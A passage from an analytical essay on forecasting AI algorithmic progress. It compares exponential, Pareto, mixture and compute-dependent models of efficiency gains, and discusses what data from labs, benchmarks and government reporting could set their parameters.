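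Alternatively, part of the gain can grow with compute. Suppose an existing method's multiplier rises as compute to the power of 0.39, as the transformer's does over the LSTM when the transformer has the full budget. If budgets grow 4.1x a year, the method adds 0.55 to the yearly log gain. Small innovations with an average log gain of 0.0275 supply the other 0.55.

| Assumption | Median year | Yearly chance of a 10x step | Average rate if compute stops growing |
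|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential gains | about 3x | practically none | 3x |
| Pareto gains, index 1.5 | about 2.4x | 1.4% | 3x |
| Small gains and rare 10x transitions | about 2.4x | 10% | 3x |
| Half the gain grows with compute | about 3x | practically none | 1.7x |

All four average 3x a year while compute keeps growing. The Pareto curve and the mixture look alike in most years but differ sevenfold in the chance of a 10x step. The exponential and the compute-dependent versions would be hard to tell apart from past data, yet they give different answers to a policymaker who asks what a limit on training compute would do. (The table also assumes that innovations keep arriving at the same rate when compute stops growing. If researchers need larger experiments to find them, all four rates would fall.)

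The transformer's growing lead counts as a gain only when measured against an older baseline such as the LSTM. Leaving such gains out can reverse a forecast's conclusion about whether progress will sustain itself. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines counts only changes that work equally well at every scale, and it comes to 2.6x from 2012 to 2023, a log gain of 0.09 a year. That is about a tenth of the 0.86 threshold for self-sustaining progress, while the combined estimate of 0.92 just passes it. The low figure is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out gains from better data. But Chan and colleagues warn that compute and software grew together in the historical record, so estimates based on it may be too high for a period in which compute is fixed.

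### What data would set the parameters?

A forecast that uses an exponential distribution needs only the number of innovations and their average log gain. A list of every change that a laboratory adopted, with each change's measured effect on a large run, would supply both. A few dozen entries would give a usable average if each measurement accounted for the changes already in place.

Estimating a Pareto index takes far more data. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of innovations in the tail, so estimating an index of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.15 takes about 100 tail innovations. If the tail is the largest tenth of all innovations, the forecaster needs 1,000 in total, or 50 years' worth at the example's rate. Pooling data from several laboratories would help only if they found different innovations.

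For the mixture, the frequency of transitions is the hardest part to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the log gain they account for between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. If we treat those as the transitions and assume that such changes arrive at random, two in 11 years is compatible with any rate from one every 45 years to one every 18 months. Neither change delivered its full benefit at once, so they are better evidence that a single idea can bring a large gain than that the gain arrives suddenly.

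Capability scores could show whether one laboratory had made a large jump. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the common scale of Ho and colleagues (2025). If compute grew 4.1x a year and efficiency 6x, a 10x gain in efficiency would be worth about 0.4 units. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, so a laboratory with as much compute as its rivals and a 10x method they lacked should have stood out. It might not have if it used the method to save money or if the method soon leaked.

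Testing the compute-dependent version requires either experiments that run an old and a new method at several compute budgets, with both well tuned at each, or periods when capabilities and compute don't grow together. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. That is evidence against a forecast in which nearly all progress depends on larger budgets, though a single year isn't enough to show what share of total progress does.

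Automation could change the parameters separately. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 solutions that AI systems had submitted on their tasks, and found that all their components were already in the published literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so the test doesn't show whether AI systems or humans are more likely to find an innovation as important as the transformer. Fast progress on such tasks is therefore evidence mainly about small gains. A forecaster who expects AI researchers to triple the rate of small innovations needs a separate reason to expect the rate of transitions to triple.

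AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report the pace of their efficiency improvements. A yearly total would reduce the largest uncertainty in these forecasts, which is the average rate of improvement. To learn about the tail, governments would also need the gain from each change and the amount of compute at which the company measured it.
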